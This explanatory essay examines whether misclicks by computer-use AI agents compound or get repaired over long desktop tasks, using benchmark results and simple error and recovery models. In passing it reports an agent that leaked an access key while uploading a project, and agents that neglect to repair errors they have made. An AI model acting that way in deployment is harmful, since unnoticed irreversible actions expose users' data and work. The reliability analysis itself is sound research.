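# Do misclicks compound or get corrected in long computer-use episodes?

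## What is a misclick, and what can happen after one?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the same interface a person uses. It receives pictures of the screen and returns mouse actions and keystrokes, so it can fill in forms, edit spreadsheets or send mail in programs that were not adapted for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers now offer such agents for office work, where a single task may take several hundred actions. Some of those actions are misclicks, which are clicks that land on something other than what the task needed. An agent can repair some misclicks and lose only time, but others ruin the task. Long tasks would almost never succeed if every misclick ruined them. Whether the agent recovers depends on what the click does to the computer and on what the agent can see afterwards.

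### The agent loop

An episode is one attempt at a task. The user gives an instruction, and the agent receives a screenshot. The agent writes its reasoning about what to do next and issues an action, the computer carries it out, and the agent receives a new screenshot. One action and the screenshot that follows it make one step. The loop runs until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit.

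*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At time t, the computer is in a state s(t), which covers everything on the machine, including windows, files and settings. The agent receives an observation o(t), usually a screenshot, and chooses an action a(t). A transition function T then gives the next state, s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)), and the next screenshot comes from that state. "Partially observable" means that o(t) leaves out some of s(t). For example, a file may have changed on the disk while the screen looks the same.

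A click in this scheme is a short line of code such as click(300, 540), where the numbers are pixel coordinates. The model therefore has to convert its intended target, such as "the Save button", into a position on the screen, a step researchers call grounding. On the 1920 × 1080 screen that Xie and colleagues used, a toolbar icon may be only a few dozen pixels wide and tall.

One way to avoid coordinates is a method called Set-of-Marks, in which software draws a numbered box around every element and the agent names a number. The agent no longer has to aim, but it can still name the wrong number. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, did worse with the boxes than with a plain screenshot and a text list of the elements. Xie and colleagues suspected that a desktop has too many elements, such as spreadsheet cells, for the boxes to help much, and some tasks need an exact point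 that no box marks.

### Missing the target and choosing the wrong one

A click can fail in two ways, and better aim fixes only the first. The agent may choose the right element but click in the wrong place. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites AppAgent, a smartphone agent, to illustrate that a small spatial error can make an action fail even when the agent has identified the correct element. Or the agent may click accurately on the wrong element, such as "Reply all" when the task called for "Reply".

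The difference also affects how easily the agent can correct the error. If it chose the right target but clicked in the wrong position, the next screenshot will often differ from what it expected. A wrong-element click lands on the element the agent chose, so the new screen may look like success.

Studies count misclicks differently. In most of the "mouse click inaccuracies" that Xie and colleagues report, the agent wrote an accurate plan and then clicked the wrong coordinates. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced each of 619 failed episodes to one decisive error. It groups misclicks with typing slips under "execution", which accounts for 19.1% of the failures. A click on the wrong element caused by misreading the screen would seem to belong in its separate "perception" category. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has no category for misclicks.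 It sorts 80 failed runs by a screen-only agent into trouble finding the right control and trouble carrying out a procedure, such as doing steps in the wrong order or skipping a confirmation. A click that landed ten pixels short could go in either group. Differences between studies in the share of misclicks may therefore reflect how the studies categorize errors as much as how the agents behave.

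### Four consequences, in one invented example

In a made-up example, a user asks an agent to email invoice 2041, a PDF, to a customer called Harbour Books. The mail program is open to an empty message. The agent has to click the paperclip icon, pick the file, enter the address and click Send.

Suppose the agent aims at the paperclip icon but clicks just below it, on an empty part of the toolbar. **Nothing happens**, so the next screenshot matches the last one and the agent has lost a step. This is the mildest outcome. But an unchanged screen can also mean that the click worked and the program is slow to respond, and an agent that clicks again too soon may open two file windows. An agent may also keep missing. Xie and colleagues describe agents that misclicked, adjusted, missed again and used up too many of their 15 steps.

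Suppose instead that the agent clicks the neighbouring insert-picture icon and **a visibly wrong screen appears**, with an image gallery open over the message. The agent can return to the message by pressing Escape if it recognises the mistake and knows how to close the gallery. When stray clicks by the GPT-4V agents of 2024 caused pop-ups or opened unrelated programs, the agents often did not know how to get back to normal.

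Next the agent opens the file window and clicks invoice 2014 instead of 2041, which is one row below. The window closes, and the message shows a paperclip and the words "1 attachment", just as it would with the right file. This misclick **changes data without a visible sign**. The repair is as easy as before (remove the file, attach the other one), but nothing on the screen shows that it's needed. The agent would have to open the attachment to find out.

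Finally, the agent might click "Send" when it meant to click "Save draft" beside it. The email goes to the customer's mail server and **leaves the agent's control**. The agent can apologise in a second email but can't recall the first, so the change is irreversible.

The cause of a misclick does not determine which of these outcomes follows. The agent may have clicked invoice 2014 because it aimed a row too high or because it misread the number, but the customer gets the same wrong invoice either way. The last click before the damage also doesn't have to be a misclick. An agent that attached the wrong file and then pressed Send on purpose made its error several steps earlier, when correcting it would have taken almost no effort.

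An outcome can also be both silent and irreversible. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports a case that was not caused by an inaccurate click. An agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a code-hosting service, as the user wanted, but the upload also leaked an access key that someone had left in one of the project's files, and the leak went unnoticed.

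### What a new screenshot can and cannot do

A recorded macro replays fixed clicks without checking the screen, so it can't respond to a misclick. If it missed the paperclip, it would carry on and type the file name into the body of the email. An agent receives a new screenshot before choosing each action, so it can recover from a misclick, for example by pressing Escape if the gallery opened or trying again if nothing happened.

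But an agent can notice the error only if the screenshot contains some evidence of it. Hu and colleagues point out that a wrong action can change parts of the machine that the screen does not show, and that the change may stay hidden for many steps until a later screen reveals it. The "1 attachment" label is a small example of this.

The agent also needs a usable memory of earlier screens, because it must compare the current screenshot with the previous one to recognise that nothing happened. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4V agents a longer history, results improved under Set-of-Marks, where text accompanies the image, but not when the history consisted of screenshots alone. Newer models read images far better, but screenshots take up a lot of a model's working memory, so developers limit how many it keeps. Hu and colleagues kept the 20 most recent. With that limit, if the agent in the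 example had picked the wrong invoice 30 steps ago, it would no longer have the screenshot of the file window, but the wrong file would still be attached.

Some agents do not see the result of each action before taking the next. *OSWorld 2.0* tested a "batched" setting, in which a model may issue several tool calls before it sees the result. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, made about 482 calls per task in 103 turns, or between four and five per turn. An early misclick in a batch can therefore be followed by three more actions before the agent sees its effect. Batching did not lower the overall completion rate, which was 20.6% with batching and 18.5% without. The difference is about two tasks out of 108, which is too small to show that batching helps, but it does suggest that these agents would not complete more tasks just by seeing the result of every action.

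An agent may also notice an error and not fix it. In the same benchmark, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's activity. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to neglect, since so many runs stalled with the work half done. That is plausible, but the percentage alone can't rule out that few errors were of a kind the agent could see and quickly fix.

### How well agents perform now

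Clicking was a weak point for agents in 2024. The best agent that Xie and colleagues tested completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. Inaccurate clicks were the most common error, appearing in more than 75% of the 550 failed attempts they examined. The clicks may not have been the only cause of those failures, because the agents also knew little about the programs they were using.

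On short tasks that gap has closed. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), an agent vendor's copy of the official results for a revised version of the benchmark, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2% in August 2026. These scores measure clicking only in part. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a research group's review of the original tasks, reports that most need fewer than ten steps, about 15% need only a text terminal, and a further 30% can rely heavily on scripts. Zhou and colleagues made agents work through the screen alone, without such shortcuts. The best agent they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of 440 desktop tasks.

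Long tasks remain harder. Those in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's binary accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while its partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, so an agent can pass most of them and still complete few tasks. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with a binary accuracy of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%.

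By September the partial scores had risen a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the subset of tasks that runs without internet access. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, and AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists it at 41.7% when every checkpoint must pass. The Fable 5.1 figures warrant some caution because OpenAI says Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading. The effect may be sizeable, since Tabbit, relaying Anthropic's release figures, lists Opus 5 at 75.4%, about five points above OpenAI's number. Even so, the share of long tasks that the best agent finishes outright seems to have roughly doubled in a few months.

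Both companies have since released stronger models. Anthropic announced its models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional workflows, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Only about a third of the test's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, so the gain is weak evidence of more accurate clicking.

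None of these success rates measures how often a click misses in a live episode. The closest figure comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can point at a given target in a still screenshot. OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's miss rate in live work could be higher than its 7.3% on this test, because the test supplies the target and so leaves out clicks on the wrong element that come from a bad choice. It could also be lower, because a working agent can use a keyboard shortcut or a terminal command instead of clicking a fiddly icon. Agents often do this, and clicks made up only 27.4% of all actions in *OSWorld 2.0*.

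## What does the independent-error model predict, and what changes if errors can be repaired?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra misses 7.3% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. If it missed that often in real work and every miss ruined the task, it would fail more than half of the tasks that needed ten clicks. It does far better than that, so it must miss less often, click less, or finish tasks despite many of its misses.

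### Success as a product

In the independent-error model, a task consists of n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the other steps. It therefore gets all n right with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, the success rate is 90% over 10 steps and 37% over 100, and it falls below 50% at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same 69-step figure when it introduces the model.

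The same formula shows how long a task an agent can manage at a target success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this result and rounds it up to a whole step. For s = 0.5, the horizon is 69 steps at p = 0.99, 139 at p = 0.995 and 693 at p = 0.999. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. The paper concludes, optimistically, that a gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, can make the manageable task ten times longer.

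The model can also be written with an error rate ε = 1 − p. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the probability of success as (1 − ε)^N and proves that it is never more than e^(−εN), where εN is the expected number of errors over N steps. Once a task is long enough that the expected number of errors reaches one, the probability of success is at most 37%.

The independent-error model assumes that the task needs every step, that p is the same at each step, that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the others, and that any error is fatal. Sinha and colleagues adopt the last three assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict a constant p. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the model "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

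Under the first assumption, n has to be the number of steps the task requires, which is usually smaller than the number the agent took. An agent's log also includes retries and detours, and Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Putting 80 into the formula would count the same errors twice, once in p and again in n. For the same reason, the 482 calls per task that Claude Opus 4.8 made in *OSWorld 2.0* are a poor value for n.

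### Letting the agent try again

The assumption that every error is fatal is the least plausible one for a computer-use agent, which can often press Escape and click again. Suppose the agent misclicks with probability q, and that with probability R it eventually puts the misclick right and faces the same step again. Call the chance that it gets the step done in the end p_eff, the effective per-step reliability. The agent either succeeds at once, or misclicks, repairs the damage and is back where it started:

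p_eff = (1 − q) + q · R · p_eff

Solving for p_eff gives:

p_eff = (1 − q) / (1 − qR)

With R = 0 this is the independent-error model, and with R = 1 every step eventually gets done. The table uses a misclick rate of 5%.

| Repair probability R | Effective per-step reliability | Success over 50 needed steps | Steps at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 27% | 27 |
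| 0.8 | 0.990 | 59% | 67 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 88% | 264 |

The agent's misclick rate, q, is the same in every row. If a fraction R of misclicks is repaired, the chance of permanently failing a needed step is q(1 − R)/(1 − qR), which is close to q(1 − R) when q is small. Repairing 80% of misclicks therefore helps about as much as cutting the misclick rate from 5% to 1%. As R rises, equal increases remove a larger share of the remaining failures. Moving from R = 0.8 to R = 0.95 removes three quarters of them, because only a quarter as many misclicks go unrepaired.

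A realistic value of R is harder to estimate. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a similar measure for Qwen3-8B, an open model that works through text commands to other software. A second model read the logs, marked the steps with explicit errors, and judged that the agent recovered from 18.74% of them later in the run. An R of that size would raise the success rate over 50 steps only from 8% to 12%. But Qwen3-8B is small, and its errors were faulty commands rather than misplaced clicks, so the figure is at most weak evidence about current computer-use agents.

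### What the repair probability is made of

A single value of R combines misclicks with very different chances of recovery. A three-state chain separates them by treating the agent as on course, off course or lost. A share h of misclicks do irreversible damage at once, such as clicking "Send" instead of "Save draft" in the earlier invoice example. Any other misclick puts the agent off course. On each step while off course, it has probability r of returning to a state from which it can retry, probability b of becoming lost for good, and probability 1 − r − b of staying off course.

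The agent may return on the first step off course, with probability r, or on the second, with probability (1 − r − b)r, and so on. These terms sum to r/(r + b), so:

R = (1 − h) · r / (r + b)

In the invoice example, r is high after the agent opens the image gallery by mistake and low after it attaches the wrong invoice. Once the wrong invoice is attached, b is the chance that the agent presses Send on each step.

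If h = 0.1, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, then R is 0.75, and an agent with a 5% misclick rate completes 52% of 50-step tasks. If the agent never became lost while off course, R would rise to 0.9 and success to 77%. Better noticing and repair could not raise success further, because one misclick in ten would still be beyond repair. To do better, the agent would have to misclick less often, for example by checking each click before making it.

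An average value of r can mislead. Suppose half of the reversible misclicks are visible, with r = 0.5, and half are silent, with r = 0.01, while b is 0.05 for both. The agent returns from 91% of the visible ones and 17% of the silent ones, or 54% overall. Putting the average r of 0.255 into the formula would give 84%. A study that averages recovery speed can therefore make agents that recover quickly from obvious errors look much more reliable than they are.

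### Repairs use up the step limit

The formula for p_eff allows unlimited retries, but real episodes have a step limit, which can make two agents with the same R perform very differently. Suppose a quick agent has r = 0.4 and b = 0.1, and a slow agent has r = 0.04 and b = 0.01. Both misclick 5% of the time and make no immediately irreversible errors. Both have R = 0.8, so without a limit both complete 59% of tasks that need 50 steps.

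The quick agent spends an average of 2 steps off course after each misclick, and its successful runs take about 56 steps on average. The slow agent spends an average of 20 steps off course, and its successful runs take about 94. With a limit of 75 steps, the quick agent still completes 59% of the tasks, but the slow agent completes only about 25%. A benchmark with a tight limit would record most of this difference as failure, although the slow agent would have repaired many of those errors with more steps.

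An agent can also stay off course without doing anything irreversible. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed to ask a colleague where some software was located. It sent the question to the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In the chain, r and b are both close to zero in this case, and the run fails because it ends while the agent is still off course. Their AI annotator found that an exhausted budget contributed to 18 of 95 failed runs by teams of agents.

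Wang and colleagues use a similar chain whose states are clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. The parameters in their example are illustrative, not measured. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05. Raising the probability that a contaminated run recovers at each step from 0 to 0.25 increases the probability that a run has not failed after 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

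Their model counts every elapsed step, including those the agent spends off course, whereas the formula for p_eff counts only needed steps. In their model, a run "survives" if it has not yet failed, whether or not the agent has made progress. With no recovery, 11% of runs survive 100 steps, but fewer than 5% are still free of errors. The other surviving runs contain an error that has not yet caused a failure. With the same parameters and the higher recovery rate, the formula for p_eff gives 60% over 100 needed steps. This is close to their model's result at that recovery rate because repairs in this example are quick.

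Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on r, the chance of returning. They reach this conclusion partly because they varied r and held b, the chance of becoming lost, fixed. R depends on the ratio of r to b, so halving b raises R as much as doubling r. For example, a mail program that held every message for a minute before sending it would lower b without making the agent better at noticing errors.

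### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The prediction also depends heavily on the assumption that p is the same for all tasks. Suppose an agent has p = 0.99 on half of its tasks and p = 0.91 on the other half, and every error is again fatal. The average p is 0.95, which would give 8% success over 50 steps. But the agent completes 61% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 31% overall. This is well above 8% because the success rate on the easy tasks is 53 points higher than that estimate, while the rate on the hard tasks can be at most 8 points lower.

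The average rises because some whole tasks are easier than others, not because steps vary in difficulty within a task. If every task had 25 steps with a success rate of 0.99 and 25 with a rate of 0.91, 7.4% of tasks would succeed, slightly below the 7.7% for 50 steps at 0.95.

Mixing tasks in this way also makes the error rate seem to fall during a run. Wang and colleagues write survival as a product of terms (1 − λ_t), where λ_t is the chance of failing at step t among runs that have not yet failed. In the mixed example, λ_t starts at 5%. By step 50, almost all surviving runs are on easy tasks, so λ_t is close to 1%, even though the agent's error rate on each task has not changed.

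*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) raises this problem in a footnote. Its main proposal is a version of p^n with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. This model predicts that the task length an agent can manage 80% of the time is always 0.32 times the length it can manage half the time, since p cancels out, leaving ln(0.8)/ln(0.5). Ord's later essay, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, replaces the constant rate with a declining one.

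The success curve alone cannot support that second conclusion either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) studies the family of curves researchers commonly fit to success against task length. A shallow enough curve can arise from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, and no curve in the family can rule out a failure rate that rises within every task. Repeated runs of the same task help to tell these cases apart. In the mixed example, two runs of one randomly chosen task both succeed 18% of the time. If all tasks were equally hard, with a 31% success rate, both runs would succeed only 9% of the time.

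Zhao also tested whether p stays the same when a task gets longer. Qwen3-8B carried out chains of 24 or 48 simple calculations, with the same first 24 steps in both. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the drop. This is text arithmetic by a small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to computer use. But the result shows that an agent's p measured on short tasks may be too high even for the first steps of long ones.

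### Do correlated failures make long tasks harder?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that failures at different steps are positively correlated, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. They say this makes long tasks "exponentially worse than the independent case", and give a lower bound on the chance of failure that grows like ε · e^(ρT), where ρ is the correlation and T is the number of steps.

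This is wrong in general. Suppose, as an extreme case, that failures are perfectly correlated, so that an agent gets every step wrong in a fraction ε of its runs and every step right in the others. Each step still fails with probability ε, but the agent succeeds with probability 1 − ε however long the task is. With ε = 0.05 and 50 steps, the success rate is 95%, compared with 8% for independent errors. The proposed bound also can't hold for large T, because it grows without limit and a probability cannot exceed 1.

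Khanal and colleagues support the claim by showing that positive correlation raises the variance of the number of failed steps. But if errors bunch together in some runs while their average number stays the same, other runs will usually have none. For two steps, the chance that both succeed is exactly (1 − ε)² plus the covariance, so positive correlation raises it. Over more steps, pairwise correlations alone do not determine whether success is more or less likely than under independence. But when the correlation comes from a shared cause, such as the difficulty of the task, success is never less likely than the independent-error model predicts, as in the example of easy and hard tasks.

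Their measurements are mixed too. They treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long, and cite two cases that fall below p^n. Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of the long tasks against a prediction of 33.0%, and Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of the medium tasks against 28.6%. Under the same rule, six of their ten models fall below the prediction on medium tasks, one of them by a fraction of a point, but eight exceed it on long tasks, including Mistral Nemo. Where a model falls short, the reason may be that the longer tasks contain harder steps. Other data also exceed the prediction. For example, *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports a result of 72.7% where the product predicts about 35%.

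The mistake seems to come from assuming that correlation means one error causes the next. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), for example, defines positive correlation as an error at one step making the next step harder, and says this "can only reduce the actual success rate" below p^n. But if every error is fatal, the run has already failed by the time the next step gets harder. Success then depends only on the error rate in runs that have had no errors so far.

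If errors become more common after the first one, p^n can even be too low, depending on how a researcher measures p. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of steps until its first error and on 20% afterward. It completes 36% of 50-step tasks without an error. A researcher who averaged over all steps in all runs would find an error rate of about 8.6%, and p^n would then predict that only 1% of tasks are error-free.

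Once the agent can repair errors, the rise in the misclick rate matters because the run continues, and its effect depends on how long it lasts. The agent with q = 0.05 and R = 0.8 completes 59% of 50-step tasks. If its misclick rate quadruples to 20% while it retries the failed step and then returns to normal, success falls to 55%. If the rate doubles to 10% but stays there for the rest of the episode, success falls to 43%.

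Sinha and colleagues found a lasting effect of this kind in a controlled test. They gave models a list of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were not. Current computer-use agents usually reason before they act, so they may be less prone to this effect.

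Observational data can't separate the two effects so cleanly. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failure may have made the next attempt harder, or the edits that fail once may be the more difficult ones.

### The older result from imitation learning

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs to copy an expert ran into compounding errors well before language-model agents existed. The learner trains on situations the expert faced, but its own errors take it to situations the expert never showed it. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

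*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result precisely. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε in situations the expert visits. The learner's expected total penalty is then at most the expert's plus T²ε. The bound contains T² because the learner has T chances to leave the expert's path and may be penalized for up to T steps after leaving it.

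The bound has a square because it adds up the damage over all steps after an error, whereas p^n counts a failed run once, whether it went wrong at step 2 or step 49. The chance of ever leaving the expert's path is still at most Tε, so the square does not mean that success falls faster than in the independent-error model.

Ross and colleagues also show that the quadratic growth can happen. They cite a problem in which a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input for the next. In training, the program always received the correct previous item and erred 1% of the time. Over 50 steps of live use, their formula for this case gives an expected 9.4 mistakes, compared with 0.5 at a constant 1% error rate.

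A second theorem gives a bound that grows linearly with the task length T, under two conditions. The error rate ε must now hold in the situations the learner gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes. And a single wrong action must add at most u to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's expected cost is then at most the expert's plus uTε. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is.

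It is therefore not enough for mistakes to be easy to repair. The image gallery in the invoice example has a very small u, since an expert would close it with one key. But an agent that has only copied flawless recordings may never have seen a gallery open by accident, and its low error rate on those recordings doesn't guarantee that it will press Escape. The theorem also doesn't help an agent that has practised on its own mistakes if those mistakes are irreversible, such as sending an email to the wrong customer, which even the expert can't recall. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

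## Do success rates fall with length as the model predicts?

Agents complete fewer long tasks than short ones, but that alone doesn't support the independent-error model, because long tasks often contain harder steps as well as more of them. To test the model, researchers have to measure how often an agent completes each part of a task on its own, multiply those rates, and compare the product with how often it completes the whole task. Few have done this. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

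*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such a test should work. The agent attempts each stage from a starting point where the earlier stages are already complete. Multiplying the stage success rates gives the predicted success rate for the whole task. The "horizon residual" is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted rate to the actual one. In the paper's example, an agent gets each of four code repairs right 80% of the time, so it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, as it might if it recovered from some errors. The residual measures the size of the mismatch but doesn't identify its cause.

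### A direct test with API calls

*APIFlow-Bench*, from the software company Postman, comes close to this design. Its agents work through API calls, which are structured text requests from one program to another, rather than clicks, so the results are only indirect evidence about misclicks. The benchmark simulates 13 software services, 11 of which have a full sequence of 20 subtasks. Postman ran 19 models five times on each subtask alone and on chains of up to 20.

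GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of the 20-subtask chains, the figure given earlier. Its average pass rate on single subtasks was 94.9%, which predicts about 35% for chains of that length. For all 19 models together, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84% on chains of two. On chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%, a residual of about −0.59. These pooled figures exclude two services on which no model passed the full chain, possibly because the instructions omitted something the grader checked. GPT-5.5's 72.7% includes them, and would be 88.9% without them.

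According to the paper, its grading explains part of the gap. A single subtask must pass all of its own checks, whereas a chain must pass only the final subtask's checks and the earlier ones that later work depends on. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 calls, so the typical successful agent must have skipped some subtasks. This breaks the model's assumption that the task needs every step. If the subtasks were equally hard and a chain in effect required only about seven of the 20, the product would be close to the actual 74.4%.

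The paper's other explanation is that a model that handles the early parts of a service tends to handle the later ones too. The distribution of failures fits this. Two of the nine remaining services account for about three quarters of the failed runs, and in nearly all of those the agent left the system in the correct final state but reported the wrong answer. On the other seven services, the models passed about 92% of the 20-subtask chains, almost the same as their 93% on single subtasks, whereas a constant risk of fatal error at each step would make the chains fail more often than single subtasks.

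Recovery may also be easier with API calls than with clicks. Each task in the benchmark starts with a failed call and an error message that contains a truthful hint, whereas an agent that attaches the wrong invoice to an email gets no error message.

### When later work builds on earlier errors

Evidence from coding suggests the opposite. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains, each drawn from one project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes.

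This comparison shows that an agent that carries on after an error can do worse on the work that follows, which matters for any agent that can continue after one. It doesn't quite test the product rule, because ChainSWE's agents inherit code that includes their own failed fixes, and the rule already counts any chain with a failed fix as failed.

Peng and colleagues also report that 318 of 663 later failures involved bugs that the same systems had fixed from a correct starting point. This count is weaker evidence than the drop in the average, because an agent that fixes 58.9% of bugs will sometimes fail on a second attempt at a bug it fixed the first time, even if the code is undamaged.

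They cite a larger drop in SWE-Milestone, which covers 98 stages of development in seven software projects. Agents scored about 80% or higher when they attempted the stages separately, but the best agent scored 38.03% working through them continuously. The separate scores have not been multiplied along the chain of dependent stages, so ordinary compounding could explain some or all of this drop.

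An early error can harm later work by damaging the code or document the agent is working on, or by staying in the agent's history and misleading it. The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues isolates the effect of the history, because it scores each update separately even if the previous total was wrong. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, so the later drop in their accuracy came from errors in the history, not from its length.

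The "thinking" models did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that these models' reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, which may explain the result. Deleting older turns also helped a non-thinking model.

A computer-use agent can't protect itself so easily, because a wrong amount it enters in a form stays there whether or not the agent remembers entering it. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in 100 repetitive desktop tasks of roughly 50 to 200 steps each, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report. An amount entered in the wrong field can displace a later entry, and any wrong amount makes the total wrong too.

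Wu and colleagues divided each task among several agents, so that each handled a small part, such as a single receipt. This did not solve the problem, because one agent's errors affected later agents. The errors presumably passed through the shared form, so a clean history would not have been enough to stop them.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Researchers have not published a product test for clicks as direct as the one for API calls, but several have run the same agent on the same desktop tasks more than once. If all tasks were equally hard and runs were independent, an agent that succeeds in a fraction s of its runs would succeed in all k runs on a fraction s^k of the tasks.

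*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenCUA-32B, an open computer-use model, succeeded in all four runs of an OSWorld task, with a limit of 50 steps. The model succeeded in 34.1% of single runs, and in all four runs on 15.5% of tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, it would have succeeded in all four on about 1%. The 34.1% may come from a separate set of runs, but even a single-run rate of 40% would predict less than 3%. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran newer models three times on OSWorld, and *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) reports three runs on the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

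| Agent and benchmark | Runs | Success in one run | Success in all runs if tasks were equally hard | Actual success in all runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B, OSWorld | 4 | 34.1% | 1.4% | 15.5% | Bu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, OSWorld | 4 | 35.2% | 1.5% | 24.5% | Bu and colleagues |
| RoTS-32B, OSWorld | 4 | 47.4% | 5.0% | 33.8% | Bu and colleagues |
| GPT-5, OSWorld | 3 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
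| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 3 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
| Base agent, OSWorld 2.0 | 3 | 28.0% | 2.2% | 22.4% | *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* |

In every row, failures are concentrated in certain tasks. OpenCUA-32B succeeded in all four runs on 15.5% of tasks. That figure would be 34.1% if it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, and 1.4% if all tasks were equally hard. The actual result is about midway between the two, so both the choice of task and luck within each run affected the outcome.

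This concentration does not by itself refute the independent-error model. A task that needs 5 clicks and one that needs 50 would have very different success rates even if every click carried the same risk. The OSWorld tasks vary widely in length, so p^n alone would produce some of the concentration.

The OSWorld 2.0 result is harder to explain in this way. Its reported success rates for one, two and three runs are consistent with the agent completing 24 of the 107 tasks three times, 9 twice, none exactly once and 74 never. If rare random slips had given every task the same 28% chance of success per run, the agent would have completed about 47 tasks exactly once. Even if each of the 74 failed tasks had only a 5% chance per run, about ten of them should have been completed once. The agent therefore seems to have had almost no chance of success on most of the tasks it failed, and random misclicks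 are unlikely to be the reason.

A repeated failure may still involve a misclick, for instance if the agent misreads the same icon every time, but other causes contribute too. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, and an agent may fail such a task however well it clicks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check. The share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. The agents could therefore do some of the tasks they had kept failing once the requirements were explicit.

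Small differences on the screen also affect the outcome. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the desktop's appearance but not the task's requirements in two of the three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of success in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

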